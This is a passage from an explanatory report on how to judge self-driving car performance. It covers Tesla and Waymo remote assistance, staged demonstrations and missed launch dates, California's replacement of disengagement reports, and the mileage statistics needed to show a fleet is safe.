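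Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both crashes happened in Austin with no passengers aboard. The third was in Houston, where the car hit a tree stump, according to ArenaEV. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, writes that the federal report, number 13781-15395, classes the crash as one with a remote operator.

Several outlets corroborate these three crashes, but the other two in Motorhead's count of five rest on the newsletter's own reading of the federal data. Two of the five happened before Tesla first removed its monitors and three after. In two of the five reports, Tesla did not list a remote operator in the field for who was driving, so a search of that field alone would have missed them.

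The public learned of the first two crashes only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash narratives. Both happened before Tesla wrote to Markey, who had asked every company about crashes in which remote help played a part. Tesla left that question out of its letter and said that answering some others would reveal trade secrets. Waymo also withheld its answer, calling it confidential, but it doesn't redact its crash narratives.

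These crashes were slow, probably in part because of the 10 mph limit. They suggest that Tesla's software could not get out of some situations by itself and that the person who took over sometimes made things worse, but they don't show that the software steered into anything.

Nobody outside Tesla can say how often remote employees drive its cars. If they drove one in every 1,000 of the fleet's nearly 2 million driverless miles, they covered about 2,000 miles, and three crashes in that distance would be a very poor record. If they drove one mile in 20, they covered about 100,000 miles. The crashes would then be less alarming, but it would be hard to keep describing remote driving as a last resort.

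### How much help do the cars need?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help, but Waymo's staffing figures imply an upper limit for its cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, which takes 200,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 mph. If each agent helps one car at a time, the cars were getting help for at most about 6% of their driving time. The true share must be lower, because agents spend some of their shifts waiting and some of them deal with collisions.

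Human Progress, a website of the Cato Institute, argues that 70 agents could not cover 3,000 vehicles unless the software handled the vast majority of situations alone. This is correct if it means that the vehicles drive without help most of the time, but requests for help could still be frequent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If each request took ten seconds, that would be enough for 4.2 million requests, or about one for every mile driven.

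Cruise, which closed its taxi service in 2024, disclosed more. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, responded that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complicated city driving. At 12 mph, the two figures are compatible if each session lasted between 15 seconds and a minute. Waymo's ceiling of 6% is above Cruise's range, so Waymo's staffing figures alone can't prove that its cars need less help than Cruise's did.

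Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, while Waymo's figures work out to one for about 43. Part of that gap may come from counting cars that are parked or charging. The ratio can also reflect regulation more than software. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed the rule. While it applied, a company needed that many staff however good its cars were.

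Several rates would make a fairer comparison:

| Rate | What it would show | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | How often the software is unsure | None of the seven companies |
| Answers that change the car's plan, per 1,000 miles | How often the help makes a difference | None of the seven companies |
| Share of driving time with a person helping | How much human work a trip takes | No current figure; Cruise gave 2–4% in 2023 |
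| Miles driven remotely | How much of the driving the software leaves to people | Tesla gives no figure; Waymo, Zoox and Aurora say they do none |
| Delay between car and staff | Whether people act on current information | Waymo, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro, in different forms; not Tesla or Aurora |
| Staff on duty per car on the road | How labour costs grow with the fleet | Waymo gives staff on duty and total fleet only |

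Waymo objects that the raw number of requests is misleading because its cars ask for help even when they could confidently go ahead, and they resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to counting the answers that changed what a car did. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objects that companies measure remote help differently. A common definition would solve that problem, and the companies already share one that distinguishes assistance from remote driving.

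Fewer requests for help would not always be better, because a company could quickly reduce them by making its cars proceed more often when uncertain. An outsider would also need figures on crashes and blocked roads. Senator Markey's office says the AV Safety Data Act, a bill he introduced in January 2026, would make companies report their miles driven and unplanned stops. Unplanned stops per mile would be a useful substitute for the missing figures, because they would include stuck cars whether or not those cars requested help.

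Waymo's expansion will also test how much its cars depend on remote staff. At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen so far, and it expects them to keep falling. If it reaches 20,000 busy cars with 150 agents on duty and its taxis don't block more streets, outsiders will have good reason to believe that the software has improved. If it needs 600, the cars will still drive without a human aboard, but they will rely on remote staff more per car than they did in 2026.

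## What do demonstrations and announced dates show?

Developers keep most figures on remote help private, but they readily release videos of their cars and dates for their next launch. A successful demonstration shows that a system did something once, in that day's conditions, but not how often it would fail if it did the same thing every day.

In a reply to a reader of a 2019 blog post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled hearing Ernst Dickmanns announce in 1987 that a car had driven itself at 90 km/h on a motorway near Munich. Brooks called the progress since then "breathtaking", but added that "average case performance does not include edge case performance". A driver using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on a motorway still has to watch the road, almost 40 years after Dickmanns's announcement.

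### What a viewer needs to know

A company releases the attempt it likes best. If a car can complete a certain route without help one time in five, a crew that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one clean run. A viewer therefore needs to know how many attempts the company made.

The route matters too, because a company can leave out a junction that its car handles badly. If engineers have rehearsed the drive or mapped the streets specially, a drive without errors is weak evidence of how the car would handle even a nearby street. Viewers also need to know who could have intervened, from the driver's seat or remotely, and what the editors cut.

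### Tesla's film of 2016

In October 2016 Tesla released a film of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Tesla wrote in the opening caption that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and was not doing anything. Elon Musk posted that the car had driven with "no human input at all".

Ashok Elluswamy, an engineer who worked on the film, testified in 2022 about how Tesla had made it (Claims Journal, 2023). Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand. Drivers took over during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. The team needed multiple takes to get a run without human intervention, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*. Elluswamy said the film was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than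 what it was selling to customers.

Tesla's filing for that year gives some idea of the runs that viewers didn't see. The company reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles of testing in California, or about one every three miles. Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, notes that nearly all of them came from four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming. An article on Consumer Watchdog's site says that Tesla drove 96% of the miles on three rainy days that month and was mainly shooting footage for advertisements.

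Musk dictated the video's opening caption, according to The Star's *Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla's self-driving capabilities* (2023), which draws on internal emails seen by Bloomberg. In one email, which Carscoops quotes, Musk told the team it was fine to "hardcode some of it" for a demonstration, because Tesla would supply the real software in a later update. He added that he would be telling the world what the car *would* be able to do, not what it could do on delivery, but Tesla wrote the caption in the present tense.

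The film proved only that a Tesla could complete one route if the company mapped it first and tried often enough. It isn't good evidence for Tesla's current approach, since the company now says its cars don't need detailed maps.

### The car that delivered itself

On 27 June 2025 a new Model Y drove about 15 miles from Tesla's Austin factory to its buyer's apartment building with nobody inside. In *Tesla sends driverless Model Y from factory to customer*, O'Kane (2025), who knew the area well, called the route complex even on a sunny afternoon. The car merged on and off a highway, turned right on a red light, went round a small roundabout and turned left across oncoming traffic. Elluswamy said its top speed was 72 mph. Musk said no remote operator had controlled it at any point.

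This was a much better demonstration than the 2016 film because nobody sat at the wheel and Tesla posted the full 30-minute recording as well as a shortened one. Elluswamy said that the company had picked a customer at random and that the car was the same as any other Model Y. But *A Tesla Model Y Drove Itself 15 Miles* (George, 2025) reports that the car apparently ran the Robotaxi software during the drive and that Tesla then switched it to the supervised version sold to owners.

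Tesla did not broadcast the trip live, as Hetzner points out in *Elon Musk's early birthday present to himself* (2025), so outsiders can't rule out earlier attempts. O'Kane adds that people had seen Tesla vehicles with lidar in the part of South Austin where the taxis operated, and asks whether the company used them to prepare for the drive. *From factory floor to front door* (newmobility.news, 2025) reports that Tesla employees were waiting at the kerb and that the car stopped in a no-parking fire zone. Musk thought this was the first such drive on a public highway, but Newsio (2025) notes that Waymo had been giving its employees driverless rides on Phoenix freeways since 2024.

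A successful 15-mile trip would not have been surprising even from software that still needed a supervisor. *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that summer that the volunteer tracker's rate was one critical disengagement every 340 miles. At that rate, a car would cover 15 miles without one roughly 96% of the time.

Eight months later, Tesla had not delivered another car this way. Electrek's *Tesla claimed first ‘autonomous car delivery’ 8 months ago* (2026) argues that the company would do so routinely if it could, because it would save millions. That is possible, but the commercial case looks weak. Tesla charges buyers a $1,390 destination fee, and having the car drive itself would save only part of that. The car could also arrive dirty or scratched, and could reach only customers who live fairly near a factory.

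Tesla's own taxi service better shows the gap between doing something once and doing it daily. In September 2026, a passenger in Austin reported that a ten-minute trip had turned into a 70-minute detour because the Cybercab still could not use highways (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*). Fifteen months earlier, an empty Tesla had driven on a highway in the same city. Tesla evidently had the software to attempt highways, but did not rely on it for daily service there.

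### The same test for Google

Waymo did something very similar in October 2015, when it was still a Google project. Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through an Austin neighbourhood in a small car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google had chosen Mahan and had been testing cars in the city for months. It didn't announce the ride until December 2016.

| What a viewer should ask | Tesla's film, 2016 | Google's ride, 2015 | Tesla's delivery, 2025 |
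|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the route? | Tesla | Google | Tesla, to a customer it says it picked at random |
| How many attempts? | Several | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Did the company map it specially? | Yes | Google mapped the streets where it tested | Not disclosed |
| Who could intervene? | A person at the wheel | No driver aboard | Nobody aboard; Tesla says nobody controlled it remotely |
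| What did viewers miss? | Takeovers and a crash in other runs | The ride itself, for 14 months | Nothing from the trip, which Tesla posted in full |

Google's ride was a single trip, so, like Tesla's delivery, it proved little about reliability. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public five years later. Tesla's first public rides without a monitor came seven months after its delivery, which suggests the delivery was more than a stunt, though those rides began in a small area with few cars.

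### Press rides and coast-to-coast drives

In January 2025, Zoox gave TechCrunch a driverless ride in Las Vegas, on 45 mph roads and side streets. Journalists on such trips can judge whether a car brakes smoothly or hesitates at junctions. But the company usually decides when and where they ride, and a single trip is unlikely to reveal a rare failure.

Customers' recordings are somewhat more informative, because the company doesn't control what they publish. In July 2025 Joe Tegtmeyer, a Tesla enthusiast, filmed a 42-minute Robotaxi ride that he described as almost perfect. The car failed to react to a train approaching a level crossing, and the safety monitor had to stop the car. Someone who watched almost any other part of the recording would have concluded that the car didn't need a monitor.

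Coast-to-coast drives are longer, but a driver supervises throughout and can intervene at any moment. Around the end of 2025, a Tesla owner named David Moss reported travelling about 2,700 miles from Los Angeles to South Carolina without taking over. This is evidence of improvement, because a car that matched the tracker's average would have about one chance in 3,000 of going that far without a critical disengagement. However, most of the route was motorway, where the tracker's average for mixed driving may not apply.

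Other owners tried, and the failures attracted less attention. In September 2025 two enthusiasts set out from California for Florida and hit debris on the motorway after about 60 miles. If 50 owners attempt the crossing and one succeeds, that success is genuine but gives a very misleading picture of the typical attempt.

A company could make its demonstrations much more convincing with little extra effort. It could let an outsider choose destinations within the stated operational design domain, announce the number of trips in advance, and publish the results of every trip.

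### Promised dates and what happened

Announced dates are easier to check than filmed demonstrations. Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every January. His 2019 post also collects several of Musk's forecasts, including the one about a million self-driving cars. BloombergNEF reported the promise of a drive from Los Angeles to New York. Fortune (2025) recorded the launch dates for June 2025, and Electrek lists the targets for the end of 2025.

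| Who and when | Forecast or plan | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels in service in 2021 | Abandoned; Ford stopped funding its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed; owners have reported supervised crossings since late 2025 |
| Musk, 2017 | People can sleep in their self-driving Teslas in about two years | Missed; possible since 2026 in unsupervised Robotaxis, but not in owners' cars |
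| GM Cruise, 2017 | Taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Three years late; paid driverless rides began in 2022, and the service closed in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Driverless public service in Phoenix that year | Opened in 2018 with safety drivers; driverless for the public from 2020 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Deals for up to 82,000 vehicles | About 4,000 taxis in October 2026 |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas in 2020 that need nobody's attention | None in 2020; about 1,300 Robotaxis in December 2026 |
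| Brooks, 2019 | No Tesla taxis without a safety driver at the end of 2020 | Correct |
| Musk, April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving themselves in the second half of 2026 | Not met; Tesla plans to admit the first customers' cars to its taxi fleet in spring 2027 |
| Musk, June 2025 | Robotaxi opens on 22 June and the first car delivers itself on 28 June | Both met, the second a day early |
| Musk, 2025 | Half the US population covered, 8–10 cities and 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025 | Missed; unsupervised rides in parts of six cities by July 2026 |

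Musk made most of the forecasts in the table, but Ford, General Motors and Waymo were also too optimistic. Waymo's figure of 82,000 cars was the maximum in its supply deals rather than a firm promise, but the company plainly expected to need far more than it has used.

Several of these promises came true late and in a reduced form. A company can also meet a launch date by cutting what it launches. In May 2025 Musk said that Tesla could in theory start its taxi service with 10,000 cars. The service opened on the promised day, but with about ten cars.

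The dates Musk met were less than three weeks away when Fortune reported them, and each was for a single event that Tesla largely controlled. The dates he missed were mostly a year or more away, and meeting them required the software to become reliable enough to drive a large fleet without supervision. A near date for a small launch is therefore much more credible than a distant date for a million cars, even when the same person announces both.

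Sceptics can also get the timing wrong. In 2019 Brooks said that a true driverless taxi would have no safety driver, take paying members of the public to destinations they chose, and run on ordinary streets. He doubted that such cars would appear within a few years. Waymo met these conditions in part of Phoenix in October 2020, although Brooks also wanted passengers to be able to go anywhere a normal taxi would. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project and was by then running Aurora, told interviewers in 2019 that he expected small deployments within five years and wide adoption over 30 to 50. His short-term forecast has held up well.

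### Does a missed date count against the car?

A missed deadline is some evidence about capability at that time. Tesla had a strong commercial reason to run a million driverless taxis in 2020, so its failure to run any strongly suggests that its software was not ready. That missed deadline is much weaker evidence about Tesla's software in December 2026, because Tesla has rewritten it since 2020. In early January 2026, someone relying on Musk's record of missed dates would have predicted another year of safety monitors, but Tesla began removing them that month.

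A company can also miss an announced date because of permits, money or factory delays, which have little to do with how well its cars drive. Recent driverless miles and crashes are far better evidence of current capability than old promises.

Musk's distant dates for driverless cars have usually slipped by years, so the plan for customers' cars in spring 2027 will probably slip as well, or start with very few cars. The 2016 film damages Tesla's credibility more than any missed date, because Tesla misdescribed what its car was doing at the time. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask for data whenever the company describes its own performance.

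### The California marketing case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case over the same confusion between what a Tesla can do and what it may do later. From May 2021, Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website for cars that were Level 2, and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

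Tesla's lawyers answered that the company had given drivers ample warning to supervise the cars. They also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal (2024). Musk had told his engineers something similar in 2016.

An administrative law judge rejected Tesla's defence. The judge found both terms misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences in California for 30 days, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed the other product Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

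Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV confirmed on 17 February 2026 that it would not suspend the company's dealer licence (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision* reports that Tesla had sued four days earlier to overturn the DMV's false-advertising ruling. Tesla argues that the DMV produced no evidence that any consumer was confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing the warnings (heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). The suit appears to be unresolved.

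The DMV's decision concerns what Tesla's words led buyers to believe about a product for private cars. It doesn't measure how often the software fails or cover the Robotaxi service in Texas.

Tesla has had more success against a separate suit by Californian buyers, who say it misled them by claiming that every car since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of them sue as a group, because they could not show that every member had seen the claim. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the case continues, and the court did not decide whether the hardware claim was true.

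## What did disengagement reports measure, and why did California drop them?

For about ten years, every company that tested automated cars on California's public roads had to send the DMV an annual report. It covered how far the cars had driven themselves and how often the automation had failed or a test driver had taken over for safety. The DMV published these reports, and journalists and analysts used them to rank the companies. The state dropped the requirement on 28 April 2026.

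### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation that followed a detected failure of the technology, or one that occurred when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with no driver, it was any deactivation that safety required. Deactivations for other reasons, such as a test driver's lunch break, did not need to be reported.

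Each report covered the year to 30 November and listed the miles every test car drove in autonomous mode each month. For each disengagement, it gave the type of road, a plain description of the cause, and who or what ended the automation.

The rule required companies to report disengagements only during testing, not on trips made under a commercial deployment permit. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts just over 9 million test miles by all companies in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, and its commercial miles were exempt. In its 2023–24 session, the California Legislature considered a bill that would have extended the requirement to commercial trips.

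### The league table

Google filed one of the first reports, with 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. According to Consumer Watchdog, 272 came from failures of the technology, a category that included broken wires and odd sensor readings. In the other 69, test drivers took control for safety reasons. Google simulated what its cars would have done without the driver and concluded that 13 of the 69 would have ended in contact with something. Depending on which events they counted, an analyst could therefore have quoted a rate of one per 1,244 miles, per 6,150 miles or per 33,000 miles for the same drives.

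Most coverage used the simplest ratio, total miles divided by total disengagements. These are approximate figures from the annual reports for 2018 and 2020:

| Company | Test miles, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Test miles, 2020 | Miles per disengagement, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,272,000 | 11,000 | 629,000 | 29,900 |
| Cruise | 448,000 | 5,200 | 770,000 | 28,500 |
| Zoox | 31,000 | 1,900 | 103,000 | 1,600 |
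| Apple | 80,000 | 1 | 19,000 | 145 |

Some of these differences were probably real. But Zoox's ratio got slightly worse as it tripled its testing, and the company still went on to open a driverless taxi service. Waymo and Cruise had almost the same ratio in 2020, with 21 and 27 disengagements, and two more at Waymo would have reversed their order. Those ratios did not reflect the gap in crash rates that Chen and Shladover later found between the two companies' driverless cars, though the software had changed by then.

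### Why the ratio misled

Companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers were required for safety, and Apple's filing for 2018 shows how much this judgment affected the results. For part of the year Apple reported practically every time the automation ended, and its total for the year was about 69,500 disengagements. It also told the DMV that it had identified only 28 "important" disengagements since July, in about 56,000 miles. Counting only those, Apple's cars averaged 2,000 miles between disengagements, which would have put them level with Zoox.

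A company could also make its list much shorter by reporting only the takeovers that prevented a collision, because Waymo's simulations in Phoenix suggested that hardly any do. That may well be the better way to count, but the resulting list can't be compared with one from a company that reports every takeover.

Companies also chose their own test roads. Suppose that system X needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 500 miles downtown. System Y needs takeovers twice as often on both kinds of street. X's developer tests mostly downtown, while Y's developer tests mostly in the suburbs.

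| System | Miles per takeover, suburbs | Miles per takeover, downtown | Share of testing downtown | Overall miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10,000 | 500 | 80% | 617 |
| Y | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 2,564 |

In 100,000 miles each, X has 160 disengagements downtown and two in the suburbs, while Y has 20 and 19. Y is the worse system, but it averages about four times as many miles per disengagement. X's developer could raise its average to 10,000 miles by testing only in the suburbs, but it would then no longer test on the streets where its software most needs work.

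Test drivers could also improve the ratio by waiting longer before taking over. Suppose the software gets into ten awkward situations and would recover from nine. A driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble produces ten disengagements. One who waits two seconds produces only one, but has less time to prevent a crash in the tenth situation.

Even companies that did well in the rankings disliked disengagement reports. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's president, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a system is ready for commercial service. The following month, Hawkins wrote in The Verge article *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* that the reports were a reminder of how few ways there were to measure success.

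### Cars the ratio couldn't cover

The ratio became even less meaningful once companies removed the driver. The old definition of a disengagement did mention driverless cars, but a taxi that stops in a junction and waits for advice may never leave autonomous mode, so a company could have many such stops and few disengagements. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority complained about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for anything from minutes to hours.

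The reporting rule did not cover driver assistance, because California's definition of an autonomous vehicle begins at Level 3. Tesla owners could therefore drive millions of supervised miles in the state without adding anything to the company's annual report. For 2019, Tesla reported no disengagements in 12.2 miles, which it had driven to film a demonstration.

The volunteer tracker for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) partly fills this gap. Owners mark a disengagement as critical if they think it prevented something dangerous. The tracker's 2025 average was 340 miles between critical disengagements. This is the closest equivalent to a California figure for Tesla's software, but it has the same weaknesses as the official reports, along with some others.

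Owners choose whether to take part and which trips to record. Suppose the true average is 680 miles between critical takeovers, and owners log every trip with a critical takeover but only half of the trips without one. The tracker will then show about 340 miles. Enthusiasts could also raise the figure by calling a frightening moment non-critical. Contributors may drive on easier or harder roads than the typical owner, and the people who receive a new version first may not be typical.

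Early results for a new release are also based on very few events. If owners log 3,400 miles and ten critical disengagements, the average is 340 miles per disengagement, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 185 to 710. The tracker is therefore better at detecting a tenfold improvement than a 30% one.

### What the reports were good for

Companies could not opt out of the official reports, which gave those reports a great advantage over the tracker and anything companies published voluntarily. At the peak, 58 companies held permits to test with a driver, and all of them had to file, even if their results were embarrassing. Without the rule, outsiders would not know how often Tesla's test cars disengaged in 2016, the year of its film.

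The reports were more useful for tracking one company over time than for ranking several. If a developer kept its counting method and test area roughly constant, a falling disengagement rate was decent evidence of progress. The written descriptions of causes could show whether the same problem recurred.

These uses suggest that the state could have tightened the definition and required companies to report miles by type of road. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its earlier rules on driverless testing records a similar request years earlier for clearer instructions, so that companies would report disengagements more specifically and consistently.

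### How the DMV changed its mind

The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 would have expanded disengagement reporting, requiring monthly reports and widening what companies had to include. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which summarises the comments and the department's replies, describes the industry as collectively opposed. Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles, argued that the extra reports would overwhelm the DMV with low-value data. Volkswagen suggested harsh braking, system failures and traffic violations as better measures. Waymo estimated that complying with the whole package of rules would cost tens of millions of dollars over two years.

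In December 2025, the California DMV proposed in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, and the final rules made that change. The DMV's main reason was that test drivers often disengage the system for routine or discretionary reasons that don't indicate a fault.

The old rule's wording weakens this reason. The DMV describes the rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one, but the text covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. Some companies reported more than that, as Apple's figures show. The main problem was that companies interpreted the same words so differently, and a new definition will fix this only if it leaves less room for interpretation.

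At the DMV's public hearing, Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance urged the agency to keep robust reporting of disengagements and braking. He said Waymo's cars had grown riskier, citing illegal turns and failures to yield. The DMV replied that reports of system failures would reflect safety-critical incidents more accurately.

However, the DMV rejected Waymo's proposal that experienced companies report how their crash rates compare with those of human drivers, instead of reporting disengagements and braking. It did so because only large fleets drive enough to produce statistically meaningful results, and because it wanted to see problems in close to real time.

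### The new measures

Companies now report four things in addition to crashes:

| Measure | What counts | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver; Level 3 cars in public use |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely | Driverless tests; Level 4 and 5 cars in public use |
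| Hard braking | A car loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | Tests only |
| Miles | Distance driven on public roads | Tests and cars in public use |

The reports on immobilisations and miles are a clear improvement, because they cover the commercial taxis that the old rule left out. Level 2 systems are still exempt. However, under its new definition of an autonomous vehicle, the DMV may consider a company's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage when deciding whether a vehicle qualifies. This may make it harder for a company to keep calling its system Level 2 while presenting it as driverless.

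### How much is left to judgement?

Each company will have to interpret the definition of a system failure, which leaves a lot open. It requires a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". A dead camera clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the definition covers a case where nothing has broken but the car pulls out in front of a cyclist and the test driver brakes, because one bad decision is not obviously a malfunction and isn't sustained. The reporting form lists software issues and the actions of other road users among the possible causes, which suggests that the DMV expects some cases like this.

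The old rule explicitly covered takeovers that drivers began for safety reasons, while the new one covers them only if the company attributes them to a malfunction. This could matter a good deal, because all 13 takeovers that prevented a collision in Google's early report were of this kind. Waymo wanted an even narrower definition, limited to failures likely to end a trip immediately. The DMV declined because that would leave out faults that require fallback or remote support without immediately ending the trip.

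San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), found similar gaps in the draft definition of an immobilisation. It asked who decides whether a lane is "active", and whether the space in front of a fire station counts when no engine is leaving. It also warned that an operator might not treat a car as unable to continue even after it had waited 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote staff. The final definition still includes "active" and counts a stop only if someone has to retrieve or drive the car.

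In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and Waymo's taxis stopped in the road, but according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee they eventually completed their trips. If no one had to drive or retrieve a taxi, its stop would not count as an immobilisation, however long it blocked the street.

Hard braking requires less interpretation because a car can measure it automatically. Waymo asked for a threshold of 8 m/s², which it said could cut the number of reports by more than 98%. The DMV kept 5 m/s², saying the higher threshold would miss many relevant conflicts, but limited the reports to faster roads, where sudden braking is more likely to cause a crash. SFMTA objected that San Francisco, where most of the state's automated driving has happened, has virtually no roads with speed limits that high. It also pointed out that a hard stop can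 be a sign of excellent driving or of a car that failed to slow down earlier, so counts of hard stops need context.

The new reports also don't solve the problem of systems X and Y. Companies must give the location of each test failure to within about 11 metres, but they report their miles as a total for each type of permit. SFMTA had asked for miles by county and large city. Without that breakdown, an outsider could map every failure in downtown San Francisco but not know how many miles the cars had driven there.

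### When will there be data?

Companies had 120 days to prepare for the new monthly reports on testing. Counted from 28 April, that period ended on 26 August 2026. For cars in public use, companies report quarterly, starting after the first full quarter under the new rules, so the first deadline is 30 September. The DMV should already have some figures.

It is less clear how much of this the public will see. Waymo asked the DMV to keep braking data confidential so that people wouldn't misinterpret it, and the rules protect trade secrets. There also appears to be a gap of almost nine months for which companies didn't have to file either kind of report. The last disengagement reports on testing run to November 2025, and the new reports begin in late August 2026.

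## How many miles does it take to show that a system is safe?

Waymo and Tesla publicise how far their cars have driven with no human at the wheel. The rarer an event is, the less a given mileage total proves about its rate. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving, and a taxi that covers 1,300 miles a week would need nearly 1,500 years to go that far. The taxi could therefore run for centuries without a death and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

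### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has a chance *r* of crashing in each mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly *e*^(−*rn*) when *r* is small, where *e* is about 2.718.

The product *rn* is the expected number of crashes in that distance. If one crash is expected, the chance of having none is 37%. The chance falls to 14% if two are expected and 5% if three are.

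Statisticians usually rule out any crash rate that would make a crash-free record less than 5% likely. After *n* miles without a crash, they can rule out rates above 3/*n* crashes per mile, which is called the 95% upper bound. For example, a fleet with three million crash-free miles probably crashes less than once per million miles. Its true rate could be far lower, but showing that would take more miles.

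*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. It used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that it was no deadlier than the average driver. The paper calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would take about 16 months.

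The human rate was almost the same in 2025, at 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. But NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 303 million miles, because a driverless fleet needs more miles to show that it matches a lower human rate.

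### Why proving an improvement takes billions of miles

Real fleets have some crashes, and chance affects how many. A count of *x* independent events typically varies by about the square root of *x*, so small counts give unreliable estimates of the crash rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20% would require enough driving to record about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

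Showing that a system is safer than human drivers can take even more miles. If the system really causes 20% fewer deaths, its developer would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion miles for an 80% chance.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
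| Its own rate to within 20%, if it matches the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A real 20% improvement on people, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion miles often quoted as a requirement for every developer applies to a system only slightly safer than human drivers. A much safer system would need far fewer. Suppose a system has 80% fewer deaths than human drivers. In 580 million miles, human drivers would have about 6.3 deaths, with only a 5% chance of two or fewer. For the safer system, that chance would be 87%. Waymo's fleet could drive 580 million miles in under three years, but 11 billion would take it more than 50. Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, which it accepts is still too few to judge its effect on deaths.

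Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone. A safety researcher objected to this framing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion. The researcher argued that any developer would take many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. The researcher still thought the simple calculation worth doing, because it exposes claims based on far too little evidence.

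### Tesla's 380,000 miles

The same arithmetic applies to Elluswamy's claim in July 2026 that Tesla's taxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents". Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* (2026) compared this with an older benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.06 injury crashes over the same distance, and about 35% of the time they would have none.

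Waymo's current benchmark is higher, at 3.77 across its cities and 3.25 in Austin. The table repeats the calculation with these rates, and with half the Austin rate to represent quieter streets.

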